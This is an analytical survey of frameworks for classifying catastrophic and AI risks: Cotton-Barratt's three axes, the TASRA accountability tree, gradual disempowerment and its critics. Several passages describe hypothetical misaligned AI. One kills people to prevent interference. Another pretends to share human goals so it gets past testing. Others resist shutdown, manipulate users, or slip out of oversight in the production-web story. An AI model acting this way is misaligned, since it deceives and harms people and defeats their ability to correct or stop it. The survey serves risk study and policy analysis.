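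A large risk has no small early stage in which people could respond, so defence has to rely on advance preparation, prevention and resilience. Leverage risks leave few chances to intervene, but blocking one step can stop most of the growth. Cascading risks usually leave more chances, and early action matters most when growth is exponential. If infections double every week, a response that begins three weeks earlier faces an eighth as many cases. "Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction" also warns against letting the cascade disable the response. For example, a government should not keep its only plan for a power cut on a computer.

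### How it reaches everyone

A catastrophe that kills billions can still leave survivors. The third axis, which the authors call the endgame, has five categories:

- Ubiquity: the harm is everywhere that people could plausibly live, as after a gamma-ray burst or the release of enough deadly toxin into the atmosphere.
- Vector: people carry the harm with them, as in a deadly pandemic with a long incubation period. It would also have to reach submarine crews, disaster shelters and isolated peoples.
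- Agency: somebody or something deliberately tries to reach everyone. The agent could be human or a machine.
- Habitat: the environment can no longer support human life, for example because dust prevents harvests for many years.
- Capability: society permanently loses an ability it needs for long-term survival. Civilization might collapse and never recover, and a later danger that an advanced society could easily have avoided would kill the survivors.

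Habitat and capability risks are indirect because they can end the species without killing everybody at the time. The distinction between direct and indirect risks is less clear in extreme cases. A disaster that killed 99.9999 per cent of eight billion people would leave 8,000. It would strictly be an indirect risk, since extinction would depend on whether the survivors could recover, but it would also have needed a way to reach almost everybody.

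The endgame affects which kind of refuge would help. A self-sufficient shelter could protect people from an infection or a ruined harvest, while a ubiquity risk might require settlements on other planets. *No Place to Hide?*, a study of how well different regions would withstand global catastrophes, found no place on Earth that is resilient against every kind of catastrophe. Australia did best across the scenarios in the literature, but it would still depend on trade and international cooperation. The features that protect a region often conflict, so strengthening its resilience against one catastrophe can weaken its resilience against another.

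### Five sorted scenarios

Each risk gets one category on each axis. Seven origins, three kinds of growth and five endgames make 7 × 3 × 5 = 105 cells, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues work through five examples:

| Scenario | Origin | Growth | Endgame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorists release an engineered pandemic | Malicious | Cascading | Vector |
| An asteroid causes an impact winter | Natural | Large | Habitat |
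| A false alarm starts a nuclear war, and nuclear winter follows | Accident | Leverage | Habitat |
| A conventional war turns nuclear, and civilization never recovers | Conflict | Leverage | Capability |
| Unforeseen rapid learning produces an AI agent that kills humans to stop them interfering with its objectives | Unseen | Leverage | Agency |

The two nuclear wars fall into the same category only for growth. Better warning systems would help prevent the war that begins with a false alarm, and emergency food would help people survive the nuclear winter. Neither measure would do much about the other war, which calls for diplomacy beforehand and, afterwards, help for survivors in rebuilding an industrial society.

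The scheme also separates the two pandemics for which Avin and colleagues had no table. A disease that passes from animals to people has a natural origin, while an escape from a laboratory whose dangers were known is an accident. Both diseases then cascade and travel with their carriers. The scheme does not cover why nobody funded veterinary surveillance. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say that their categories identify useful policies but not the obstacles to adopting them, and they refer readers to Avin and colleagues' prevention failures for those obstacles.

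### What the order in time adds

The axes follow the course of a catastrophe, unlike those of an ordinary grid, which can come in any order. Each one therefore corresponds to a time when somebody could still stop the catastrophe. A planner who knows that two risks differ in origin but share their growth and final reach can assign prevention to separate agencies and fund response and resilience once for both.

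The order also allows for a case that changes character, since a catastrophe could begin as an accident and end with a deliberate attempt to kill everyone. On the causal source axis, a classifier would have to choose between accident and misuse or count the case twice. The sequence also differs from a decision tree because no answer about the origin ends the sorting.

Slow harms fit the sequence less well. Greenhouse gases accumulate over generations, and no date separates preventing climate change from responding to it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note a related problem in classifying its origin, which changes from latent to commons as people learn what their emissions do.

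### Multiplying the chances of failure

Time order also makes it possible to calculate a probability. Let *c* be the probability that a risk gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe in some period, such as the years to 2100. Let *g* be the probability that it becomes a global catastrophe, given that it has got past prevention, and *e* the probability that it causes extinction, given that it has become global. The probability of extinction from that risk is then

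*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*

Take an engineered pathogen with the invented values *c* = 0.10, *g* = 0.20 and *e* = 0.05. The result is 0.0010, or 1 in 1,000. The table shows what happens when a planner halves one factor, or reduces it by 0.02:

| Change | *c* | *g* | *e* | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.0010 |
| Halve *c* | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.0005 |
| Halve *g* | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.0005 |
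| Halve *e* | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.025 | 0.0005 |
| Reduce *c* by 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.0008 |
| Reduce *g* by 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.0009 |
| Reduce *e* by 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.0006 |

Halving any factor halves the result, but a reduction of 0.02 helps most when applied to the smallest factor. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise planners to ask how many times they could halve each factor with the money they have. A factor close to 1 is often hard to halve. If a large asteroid strikes, the catastrophe will almost certainly be global, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would spend nothing on stopping its growth and divide the money between deflection and food security.

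In most other cases they recommend funding all three layers, because the cheapest improvements to any one layer soon run out. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the first 10 million dollars spent on a layer halves its chance of failure and each further 10 million cuts what remains by a quarter. Spending 30 million evenly across the layers would reduce the risk to 1/8, or 12.5 per cent, of its original level. Spending it all on one layer would leave 1/2 × 3/4 × 3/4, or 28 per cent. With only 10 million there would be no reason to split the money, and they accept that defence in depth tends to be best only for large budgets.

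The last factor is the hardest to estimate, since humanity has never gone extinct. The review *Extinction of the human species* concludes that it is unclear how plausible it is that nuclear war, pandemics or environmental damage would cause extinction. If *e* in the example could be anywhere from 0.0005 to 0.05, *p* could be anywhere from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. This uncertainty makes it hard to compare risks. It matters less when dividing money among the layers of defence against a single risk, because halving *c* halves *p* whatever the value of *e*.

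### One cause that defeats several layers

One cause can break through several layers of defence, even though the word "layers" suggests separate barriers. A terrorist group clever enough to get past prevention could release its pathogen in many cities at once to overwhelm the response, then look for the shelters. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recognize that agency risks are dangerous partly because the attacker can anticipate how people plan to survive.

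A damaged institution can have a similar effect without any attacker. If the same health agency inspects laboratories, coordinates quarantine and distributes food, a budget cut weakens all three defences. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call such conditions, including regional wars and bad global governance, risk factors. Their example is the runway collision of two aircraft in Tenerife, the deadliest accident in aviation history. A terrorist attack on another airport had diverted traffic there, and the congestion prevented controllers from routing taxiing and departing aircraft separately.

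Combining safety techniques can reduce risk far more if their failures are independent. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten techniques that each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion. If the techniques always fail together, the chance is one in ten, the same as with a single technique.

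Dung and Mai then compare seven real or proposed techniques for making AI safe against seven conditions under which they might fail. They find that the techniques that are cheapest to adopt share almost all their weaknesses, because they rely on the same training process and on people or AI systems being able to judge a result more easily than produce it. Other pairs of techniques have weaknesses that hardly overlap. Dung and Mai call the analysis exploratory, and it rests on their judgement rather than on experiments. Because all seven techniques belong to prevention, the analysis shows how a single layer may protect less than it appears to, but it does not measure the dependence between prevention, response and resilience.

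### How far conditional probabilities help

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' formula does not require the layers to be independent, because *g* and *e* are conditional on the earlier failures. The product is correct however closely those failures are connected, though there is a danger that somebody will put in the wrong numbers.

Multiplying the average failure rates of several layers of defence can badly underestimate the probability of extinction. Suppose there are three layers, and one danger in ten comes from a capable adversary who defeats each layer with probability 0.9. The other nine in ten are ordinary accidents, which get past each layer with probability 0.1. Averaged over all dangers, each layer fails 18 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18), so multiplying the averages gives a probability of extinction of about 0.6 per cent (0.18³). If the layers fail independently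 for each kind of danger, the correct figure is about 7.4 per cent (0.1 × 0.9³ + 0.9 × 0.1³).

Half of the dangers that get past prevention come from the adversary, which raises *g* to 0.5. Nine in ten of those that also get past the response come from the adversary, which raises *e* to 0.82. The true figure is therefore 0.18 × 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.0738, or about 7.4 per cent, nearly thirteen times the estimate that ignored the connection.

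Conditional probabilities solve the calculation problem if someone can estimate them, which requires imagining a world where prevention has already failed and asking what else would probably have gone wrong. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne consider four layers of protection against destruction by AI. Scientific barriers might keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity might ban the research. If powerful AI arrives anyway, its goals might keep it from destroying humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable systems whose goals are destructive. Cappelen and colleagues assess each layer assuming the earlier ones have failed. If each has a 50 per cent chance of working under that assumption, the probability of destruction is 0.5⁴, or 6.25 per cent.

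Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, accepts the formula but doubts its final estimate, the 50 per cent chance that oversight works. Grossi argues that people would probably use AI to oversee AI, which would not work if nobody had managed to give AI safe goals. If half the probability of successful oversight depends on such methods, the chance that oversight works after the goals have gone wrong drops from 50 to 25 per cent. The probability of destruction then rises by half, to 9.4 per cent. Counting a research ban as a form of oversight brings it to 10.4 per cent. Grossi admits that assigning equal probabilities out of ignorance is controversial, and Cappelen and colleagues could reply that their 50 per cent already assumes unsafe goals. But the example shows how easily a general estimate for a layer can be mistaken for an estimate of that layer after an earlier one has failed.

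The halving rule has a deeper problem, because a measure that halves *c* can also change *g* and *e*. In the earlier example, the adversary and ordinary accidents each account for half of the failures of prevention. A safety programme that stopped all the accidents would halve *c* from 0.18 to 0.09, but *g* and *e* would both rise to 0.9 because only the adversary would remain. The probability of extinction would therefore fall only from 7.38 to 7.29 per cent. A programme that stopped the adversary instead would also halve *c*, but it would reduce the probability to 0.09 per cent. The rule works only if prevention leaves *g* and *e* unchanged, for example by stopping the same share of both kinds of danger.

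Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, make the same point about recovery. An intervention can mainly prevent catastrophes from which humanity would have recovered, which makes the remaining ones look worse even though the total risk has fallen. They describe the product of conditional probabilities as an accounting identity, not a causal proof. It calculates the risk correctly but cannot show what an intervention would do.

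Even a failed attempt to strengthen one layer can affect another. In Grossi's example, humanity tries to ban AI research and funding disappears, but a powerful system appears anyway, and the people who have to control it have only outdated methods. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mention that travel restrictions during a pandemic could slow research on a treatment but might also hinder terrorists. They acknowledge that their model omits such interactions. Their advice to spread money across the layers is most reliable for hazards that do not adapt, such as asteroids, and for layers that do not depend on the same institutions.

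### Where AI fits

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classify the origin of their AI agent as unseen because, when they wrote, nobody knew of a machine-learning algorithm that could behave this way. They classify its growth as leverage because they assume that a single algorithmic improvement would set off the rapid learning, but they say the growth could instead be a fast cascade. The endgame is agency because the system kills people deliberately.

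The label "unseen" fits misaligned AI less well than it once did. It depends on what the people doing the risky work know, and Google DeepMind, where Shah and colleagues work, now has a published plan for misaligned AI. If such a developer lost control of a system, the origin would count as an accident under the scheme, and the recommended prevention would change from searching for unknown dangers to engineering against a known one. Two people can therefore classify the same scenario differently because they assume it happens at different times.

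The origin axis has no good category for a race between a few companies. Each company may know the danger and go ahead because the others will, as in a commons risk. But a few companies usually employ too few people to qualify as "many", so the result counts as an accident. Someone relying on that label would naturally turn to fail-safe designs and could easily overlook an agreement between the companies.

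AI is also the clearest case of one cause defeating several layers. Dung and Mai describe how a system could pretend to share human goals until people can no longer stop it. The deception would get the system past testing and delay the response, and an agent that wanted nobody to interfere would have a reason to seek out survivors. If *g* and *e* are both close to 1 for such an agent, the reasoning about asteroids applies here too and favours spending most of the money on prevention. However, Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people can often shut down a system that runs on known hardware. This becomes harder when the system's activity extends across several organizations, or when essential services depend on it.

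Sienicki and Sienicki also consider a route with no sudden catastrophe, in which people gradually hand over important decisions and permanently lose the ability to take them back. They count this as an existential outcome even if everybody survives in comfort. They calculate the total probability by multiplying the chance of a catastrophe by the chance that it leads to permanent loss, then adding the probability of reaching such a loss without a catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' product does not include this second term. Their capability category could cover a society that takes hundreds of years to lose control and eventually dies out, but their formula would still require a global catastrophe before the extinction.

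## Sorting AI risks by who is accountable

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classify the start of a catastrophe by how many people caused it and what those people knew and intended. In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) ask similar questions about the creators of an AI technology, but in a fixed order, beginning with whether anybody in particular is accountable for the technology. They sort societal-scale harms, which affect a whole society or a very large number of individuals. The harms range from systematic discrimination to human extinction, so many are far smaller than a global catastrophe.

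According to Critch and Russell, most earlier papers on the largest AI risks focused on a single advanced system with the wrong goals. They wanted a scheme that also covered systems that interact in ways nobody planned and systems that work properly but serve harmful purposes.

### The five questions

The accountability tree consists of five yes-or-no questions, and a "no" to any of the first four ends the sorting.

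| Question | If no | If yes |
|---|---|---|
| Is a unified group, such as a company, army or social movement, primarily accountable for creating the technology? | Diffusion of responsibility | Continue |
| Do the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? | Bigger than expected | Continue |
| Do they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? | Worse than expected | Continue |
| Do they intend it to harm anyone? | Willful indifference | Continue |
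| Are they mainly state actors, working for a government? | Criminal weaponization | State weaponization |

Critch and Russell's tree separates foresight from intention, so the developers Krueger had in mind, who accept some risk to humanity for personal gain, come under willful indifference.

### Diffusion of responsibility

Some technologies have many separate creators, none of whom is primarily accountable. Critch and Russell cite the 2010 "flash crash," in which trading algorithms from many companies interacted and caused US share prices to plunge. They also imagine a free program that predicts whether a person will be arrested within a year. Employers use it to screen applicants, so people who resemble past offenders cannot find work, and some of them steal to get by. The police use it too, and each arrest makes the next prediction more confident. Nobody intended to create this cycle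 of discrimination, and no single organization runs it.

Their main story, the production web, extends the idea to all of humanity. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning, and competing companies use it to build "management assistants", which read a firm's accounts and messages and recommend profitable decisions. Managers soon find they can automate most of their jobs by letting the software direct their staff. Versions of the software spread through nearly every industry and sometimes replace chief executives. One company produces an engineering assistant that can improve the management software.

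In this scenario, within a few years software and robots can do almost any job faster and more cheaply than people. Productivity soars, living standards rise in almost every country, and most workers who lose their jobs receive generous payments. Some firms insist on keeping human staff, but they cannot match their competitors' prices. Eventually almost every company closes or automates completely. In Grey and Segerie's retelling, no firm plans this outcome. Each firm automates one department at a time, and shareholders revolt when a more cautious firm's returns fall behind.

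Automated companies in materials, construction, utilities and freight then start trading with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Together they form a "production web" of companies that supply one another and need nothing from anyone else. They still sell cheap goods to the rest of the world. Their software is optimizing for a vague mixture of profit, size, market share and status, which it learned by imitating human business leaders.

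The turning point is hard to notice. Auditors learn little because the companies leave few records that people can read, and even board members cannot tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. By the time everyone is certain, people depend on the companies for basic needs and cannot stop them. The companies use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen. If people manage to shut them down, they face decades of economic disruption and possibly famine. Otherwise humanity fights a war against the companies, or dies out before it can organize a defence.

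Critch and Russell analyse the story in four steps:

1. The technology spread while it was helping the people who used it.
2. People gradually handed control to AI systems, because competition favoured companies that automated their own work and dealt with other automated companies.
3. People could not agree on when to slow the process or stop it, or by how much.
4. Once the companies had formed a closed loop, neither production nor consumption gave them a reason to protect people, and they eventually became harmful.

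Critch and Russell argue that people could lose control of an industry they had built, and point to oil and tobacco companies, which have long obstructed regulation. They also mention ants that feed on acacia trees until they can digest nothing else, and then have to protect the trees.

The fourth step is less secure. A company whose software faithfully served its shareholders could also automate completely and trade with the others, then spend its profits on things the shareholders want. In the story the software has imperfect, imitated goals, so part of the problem is misalignment inside each company. A defender could reply that companies with faithful software can still ruin what nobody owns, such as the atmosphere, if each one's shareholders gain from polluting it. That seems right, but the argument then depends on the third step, because governments have sometimes agreed to limit pollution.

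Critch and Russell therefore propose mainly collective remedies. They compare algorithms with food, in which traces of lead can slowly damage a population's mental health without anyone noticing a problem with a single meal. Regulators would classify and test algorithms as they do food and drugs, and companies would report their use of computing power as they report their use of money. One or more institutions would also have to monitor how automated systems interact worldwide and check whether people could still shut them down, because each company might look harmless when audited individually. Critch and Russell think this would require a new discipline drawing on control theory, economics, law and political theory.

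### Creators who misjudge the effects

Even when one group is accountable for a technology, its effects can surprise that group. In the story illustrating the "bigger than expected" category, a company tests a chatbot that advises people about stress. Users like it, so the company releases a free version, which more than half of people in their twenties come to use regularly. The chatbot often tells users to get some distance from the source of their stress. Test users took this advice lightly, but the company had not recruited groups of friends for testing. Now whole groups of friends receive the same advice and leave their jobs or colleges together.

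Critch and Russell suggest designing AI systems to predict their own impact, avoid affecting areas of life outside their purpose, and act more cautiously as the number of copies grows. For example, a million copies of a bot that each persuaded one person to have lunch in Central Park would fill the park, even though a single copy would only give someone a pleasant walk. When Critch and Russell wrote, researchers had hardly tried such methods outside the laboratory.

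"Worse than expected" covers technology that its creators meant to have a large, beneficial effect. In the example, an email assistant suggests replies and privately explains them to the user. It learns from whether people send its suggestions, and they send more of them when the explanation makes them nervous about offending somebody. The assistant therefore learns to encourage secrecy and suspicion. Years later, many people distrust one another, and the creators wish they had asked users how they felt as well as counting how often they used the assistant.

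One partial remedy is the assistance game, a design in which an AI system tries to satisfy a person's preferences but is uncertain what they are, and learns about them from the person's behaviour. Deceiving the person would spoil this source of information, so the system has less reason to deceive. Critch and Russell acknowledge that designers can specify the game wrongly, and that its simplest form ignores the possibility that the technology changes what people want. Serving one user well also does not guarantee a benefit to everyone else.

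### Creators who foresee or intend harm

The story illustrating willful indifference involves almost the same technical failure as the email assistant story. A company's automated testing system discovers that it can attract customers by leading them to create problems for each other that only the company's products solve. Employees complain, but the company keeps putting off changing a profitable strategy. An outside auditor finds nothing because nobody can understand the system, and no law requires the company to make it understandable. A better measure of customers' well-being would not be enough here, since the company already has reason to suspect harm. Critch and Russell call for binding industry standards and for AI systems whose decisions auditors can interpret.

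For criminal weaponization, they give two brief examples instead of a story. Someone could use an algorithm that pilots delivery drones to carry explosives, or alter a therapy program to inflict psychological trauma. They suggest combining a program with a filter that rejects dangerous requests, then scrambling the combined code so that nobody can remove the filter. Cryptographers had made progress on the theory behind this scrambling, but in 2023 the methods were too slow for practical use.

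State weaponization includes the use of AI in war, civil war and law enforcement. Critch and Russell point out that drones could kill people in large numbers, although some people hope similar drones will fight battles without human casualties. Computer scientists can refuse to build such weapons. Critch and Russell also suggest, as a long shot, that AI could reduce the incentives for war by helping governments negotiate treaties or share control of powerful systems. Even with a good mediator, the proposal that both sides most readily accept may treat one of them badly in a way that side cannot foresee.

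### Exhaustive by construction

The tree's endpoints cover every possibility because each question has only two possible answers, and each answer leads to another question or an endpoint. Critch and Russell compare it to a fault tree, a diagram that safety engineers use to trace a failure to its possible causes. The event to avoid is at the root, and every branch tests a condition.

Real fault trees are less complete than this suggests. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), a NASA manual, cautions that such a tree includes only the faults the analyst considers realistic. The accountability tree avoids this limitation by using very general categories. "No unified group" covers every combination of separate creators, including ones nobody has imagined, but it doesn't identify which combinations to worry about. Critch and Russell describe diffusion of responsibility as a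 hedge in case the other five outcomes leave something out. They say an earlier grid by Roman Yampolskiy had such a gap because it assumed that a system's creators share one intention.

Critch and Russell think a taxonomy must reveal new risks or point to helpful interventions. They give the example of sorting harms by whether the day of the month is a prime number, which is exhaustive but useless.

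By that test, the tree does better on interventions than on discovery. When announcing *TASRA* online, Critch hoped it would show the value of logically exhaustive arguments for identifying risks. But Critch had already described its most striking risk, the production web, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, a post about ways humanity might die out without any single person or machine being the cause. The tree usefully gave an existing worry a prominent place, but that isn't evidence that working through its questions uncovers new risks.

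### Combinations lost in the fixed order

The tree reduces the 32 possible combinations of answers to six outcomes. Some of this loss of detail is harmless. If no unified group created a technology, there may be no shared expectation or intention to record, so the 16 combinations with that answer can reasonably count as one. Of the 17 combinations that remain, bigger than expected covers eight, worse than expected four, willful indifference two, and the two kinds of weaponization one each.

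Some of these mergers lose important distinctions. Suppose a gang writes an AI program to extort money from one firm and expects no wider effect, but the program spreads and shuts down hospitals around the world. Because the gang did not expect a major impact, the case counts as bigger than expected, like the advice bot, and the classification does not record the gang's criminal intent. The remedies for that category, professional standards and limits on a program's impact, would help little because a gang has no interest in either.

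The question about state actors applies only if the creators intend harm. A government that knowingly tolerates damage from its own software therefore receives the same label as a company that does so, even though a regulator that can punish the company may have no power over the government.

The tree also poorly describes developers who foresee a risk and try to prevent it. Critch and Russell mention a 2023 statement in which leading AI scientists and executives called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. A developer who signed it and then spent heavily on safety would expect a substantial risk without intending any harm. If a catastrophe followed, the tree would classify it as willful indifference. Adding a question about whether the creators took reasonable precautions would separate careful developers from negligent ones.

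Critch and Russell have good reason to ask about unified creators first. They want to show where to look for risks and what policies might work, and a regulator needs a different plan when they cannot find anyone to regulate. Users can still answer the remaining questions after the tree has given its result, and Critch and Russell encourage people to explore other taxonomies. But these points do not justify leaving out intent, which is often known and usually changes the remedy.

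*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) instead records each property separately. It lists gradual loss of control as unintentional, involving several agents, and variable as to who or what is responsible. Someone using the accountability tree would stop before recording intent if they found no unified creator.

### Creators and outsiders

All five questions concern the people who created a technology, while criminal weaponization is largely about people who misuse technology that others created. The company that wrote the algorithm for delivery drones did not intend to harm anyone. Treating the company as the creator would make a bombing "worse than expected", or "bigger than expected" if the company had thought the algorithm unimportant. Critch and Russell's diagram lists the unexpected repurposing of a research prototype under "bigger than expected".

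The best reply is that someone who modifies a system creates a new one. Criminals who adapt a drone controller to deliver bombs are then the creators of the adapted controller, and they intend harm. This reply works for both of the paper's examples, but less well for a criminal who asks an ordinary, unmodified AI model for help. Treating both the developer and the criminal as creators would not solve the problem either, because they are not a unified group, and much deliberate misuse would then be classified as diffusion of responsibility.

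A better solution is to use the tree twice, once for the developer and once for the user. A developer who knew about the danger and released the model without safeguards would be classified under willful indifference, and the user under criminal weaponization. Both labels are useful because the remedies apply to different people. For instance, the developer can use obfuscation before release, while police can act only against the criminal. However, the scheme then no longer gives one answer per case.

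### AI systems with aims of their own

Critch and Russell's scheme has no separate category for AI systems that deceive people and resist being switched off. They discuss such behaviour under "worse than expected", since a system trained to please its users might learn to trick them or make itself hard to turn off. But the category depends on who built the system and what they thought about it. The same system would count as "willful indifference" if its creators had foreseen a substantial risk, "bigger than expected" if they had considered it a minor research project, and "diffusion of responsibility" if many unconnected groups had built it. Someone counting cases of misaligned AI would therefore have to look in four categories.

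The tree can be defended on the grounds that it classifies human accountability, and laws and professional standards apply to people. A regulator can require a negligent company to change its practices, whatever its AI system was trying to do. This is a good reason not to treat the AI as the accountable party, but the classification does not help engineers, who need to know whether a system was pursuing a goal of its own or made an error. Shah and colleagues separate misalignment from mistakes for this reason, and neither label depends on how many groups built the system.

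### Gradual disempowerment

Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) later developed the idea of harm without a responsible party in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*. They reviewed 86 papers and found 13 categories of risk and 50 sources of risk. Unclear responsibility is one of the sources, so it can contribute to several harms, such as economic disruption or the erosion of democracy. They describe Critch and Russell's tree as focusing on relevant stakeholders rather than categories of risk.

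The more influential development is gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that people could permanently lose influence over society as AI slowly replaces them, without any sudden takeover. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues say that Critch and Russell's account of the production web matches the risk they have in mind, and they extend that account from the economy to culture and the state.

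Kulveit and colleagues observe that these systems broadly give people what they want, though far from perfectly. One reason is that people steer them on purpose, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. A less visible reason, which Kulveit and colleagues think matters more, is that the systems have always needed human work and thought to function. If AI removed that need, people would lose influence even if nobody set out to take it.

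In the United States, about 60 per cent of economic output goes to workers, and consumer spending equals about 70 per cent of output. Workers' spending directs production towards what they want. If AI systems did most of the work, households would have much less to spend unless governments redistributed income on an unprecedented scale.

Governments depend on people too, as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator needs people to staff the security forces, and they can refuse orders. Some states that are funded by oil revenue already depend less on their citizens and respond to them less. A government that taxed AI companies and used automated police would have even less reason to respond to its citizens.

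Culture has a similar safeguard. An ideology that badly damages the communities that hold it tends to disappear along with them. If AI systems could create and spread ideas among themselves, a destructive ideology could outlast its human believers.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one of these systems to correct another can turn an economic problem into a political one. If the state taxed AI companies to support people who had lost their wages, for instance, citizens would depend on the government for their income while the government no longer depended on them for taxes. In the milder outcome, people remain prosperous but their share of influence shrinks. In the extreme outcome, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford necessities. Either outcome could occur even if every AI system followed its instructions.

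Gradual disempowerment exposes a weakness in the accountability tree's first question. If many companies built the AI systems, the case counts as "diffusion of responsibility". If one company supplied nearly all of them, there would be a unified creator, and the case would count as "worse than expected" or "willful indifference", even though people lost their influence in the same way. The many firms, governments and consumers that adopt AI make the important decisions, and they may all buy it from the same supplier. Critch and Russell's description of the outcome does mention responsibility for "creation or use", but the question covers only creation.

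Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring the loss of human influence, for example by tracking AI's share of economic output and the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. Governments could tax revenue from AI and require human oversight of critical decisions. People might also have AI delegates to argue for their interests. But Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because companies will try harder to get around the rules when the forbidden uses are more valuable. Countries that limit AI could also lose power to those that do not. They say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

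Critch is more pessimistic about the outcome. Kulveit and colleagues quote his 2024 estimate of an additional 50 per cent chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI in a way that leads to extinction. This is one researcher's judgement, and the argument from human dependence does not produce a probability.

It is also hard to tell when disempowerment has become permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki represent effective human influence on a scale from 0 to 1, but a low score describes only the moment of assessment, not whether people could regain influence later. Any score also depends on value judgements, since an average can hide who holds influence and over which decisions.

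### Objections and replies

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 response, rates gradual disempowerment about ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. It argues that people are often selfish and incompetent, so handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be very good, and refusing to do so could be a grave mistake. It adds that society might deal with problems as they appear. This argument is persuasive where people can judge the results and take a decision back, but Kulveit and colleagues worry that each transfer of control weakens people's ability to reverse the next one.

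In a follow-up post, *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit says many objections work like a shell game. An economist expects the state to solve the problem, while someone who studies the state expects culture to solve it. Each answer is reasonable alone, but all of these systems would be losing their dependence on people at the same time. The comparison is fair to critics who simply point to another institution, but it does not show that every institution would fail. Some might adapt faster than companies could automate.

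Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, gives the most detailed reply from that year in *Why do we need social singularity?* He argues that gradual scenarios treat technology as the force that drives history and people as onlookers. He says these scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse, and leave out the interpretations, protests and conflicts through which societies change a technology's course. He cites the Luddites (English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812) and recent strikes over AI in the creative industries. Professionals threatened by AI may also be better placed to organize than earlier workers were.

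Jedlička is right that Kulveit and colleagues say little about organized resistance. But they do consider ways society might correct itself, and argue that these could move the problem elsewhere. His historical examples also partly count against him, because he accepts that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. Resistance would have the best chance while employers and governments still needed people, since workers can't put pressure on a company by striking if it doesn't need them. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether people would recognize the danger before losing that leverage.

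Jedlička's point about differences between countries is harder to answer. Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss that is global and permanent, whereas he expects the European Union, China and the United States to take different paths because their institutions differ. The European Union's tradition of social protection might help it absorb job losses, and the Chinese government could control the use of AI more tightly. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that countries that hold back lose out to those that don't. That could well happen, but it depends on how large an economic and military advantage the others gain, which neither side estimates. Jedlička's alternative may not be peaceful either, because he thinks fear of advanced AI could cause severe social conflict before the technology arrives.

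Two other papers from 2026 look for the process at a smaller scale. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* attributes disempowerment to institutions that come to see human deliberation as slow and expensive, and rationally eliminate it. *Who's in Charge?* studies disempowerment in people's actual use of AI chatbots. Following a chatbot's advice is not disempowering in itself, but it can become so if it distorts someone's view of reality or leads to value judgements that are not really their own. If teams of people and AI systems produced work that reflected human values less well but still outcompeted people working alone, the effect could spread through the economy. Such patterns would show how the process might begin, but not that it is irreversible. *Who's in Charge?* describes Kulveit and colleagues' scenario as more permanent and pervasive.

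Lawmakers could also try to create a responsible party where none exists. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a legal form called the A-corp for assigning liability for what AI agents do. To the objection that A-corps would speed up gradual disempowerment, the paper responds that governments could redistribute the gains from automation, especially to people who lose their jobs. It adds that other kinds of disempowerment need political remedies. Liability would give the victim of an AI agent's fraud somebody to sue. It would do much less about a company that lawfully replaces its staff, because a court would have no grounds to award damages.

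## Sorting AI risks by the number of people and AI systems involved

The accountability tree classifies risks by whether one group created a technology, but not by how many people use it. Three years earlier, in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) had counted both the people who hand tasks to AI systems and the AI systems that do the work. They call handing over tasks "delegation" and prefer that word to "alignment" because it is easier to apply to groups. If ten people each have an AI system, "aligned" could mean that each system serves its own user, or that the ten systems together produce a result the ten people want.

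### Four cases of delegation

Multiplicity combines two axes, the number of human stakeholders and the number of AI systems. Each has only two answers, one or many, and the labels put people first:

| | One AI system | Many AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| One stakeholder | Single/single: an owner has one program run a bottle factory | Single/multi: a company runs a fleet of delivery robots |
| Many stakeholders | Multi/single: the partners who built a powerful system disagree about how to use it | Multi/multi: competing investors trade through their own algorithms |

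An institution can count as one stakeholder if it is united enough for an AI system to treat it as one person. Critch and Krueger leave open when an institution meets that condition. They count AI systems as separate if a lot of information flows within each system and relatively little between them. Both conditions are matters of degree, so two people could classify the same company or computer network differently.

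The third axis consists of three human abilities. Critch and Krueger quote a 1960 example from the mathematician Norbert Wiener that illustrates all three. A program runs a bottle factory to maximize output, and the owner may go bankrupt with a warehouse full of unsold bottles before realizing that production should have stopped six months earlier.

- Comprehension is the ability to understand how an AI system works and what it will do. It would have let the owner foresee the surplus.
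- Instruction is the ability to convey what the system should do, such as matching output to sales.
- Control is the ability to keep or regain command of the situation when the other two fail, for example by shutting the factory down.

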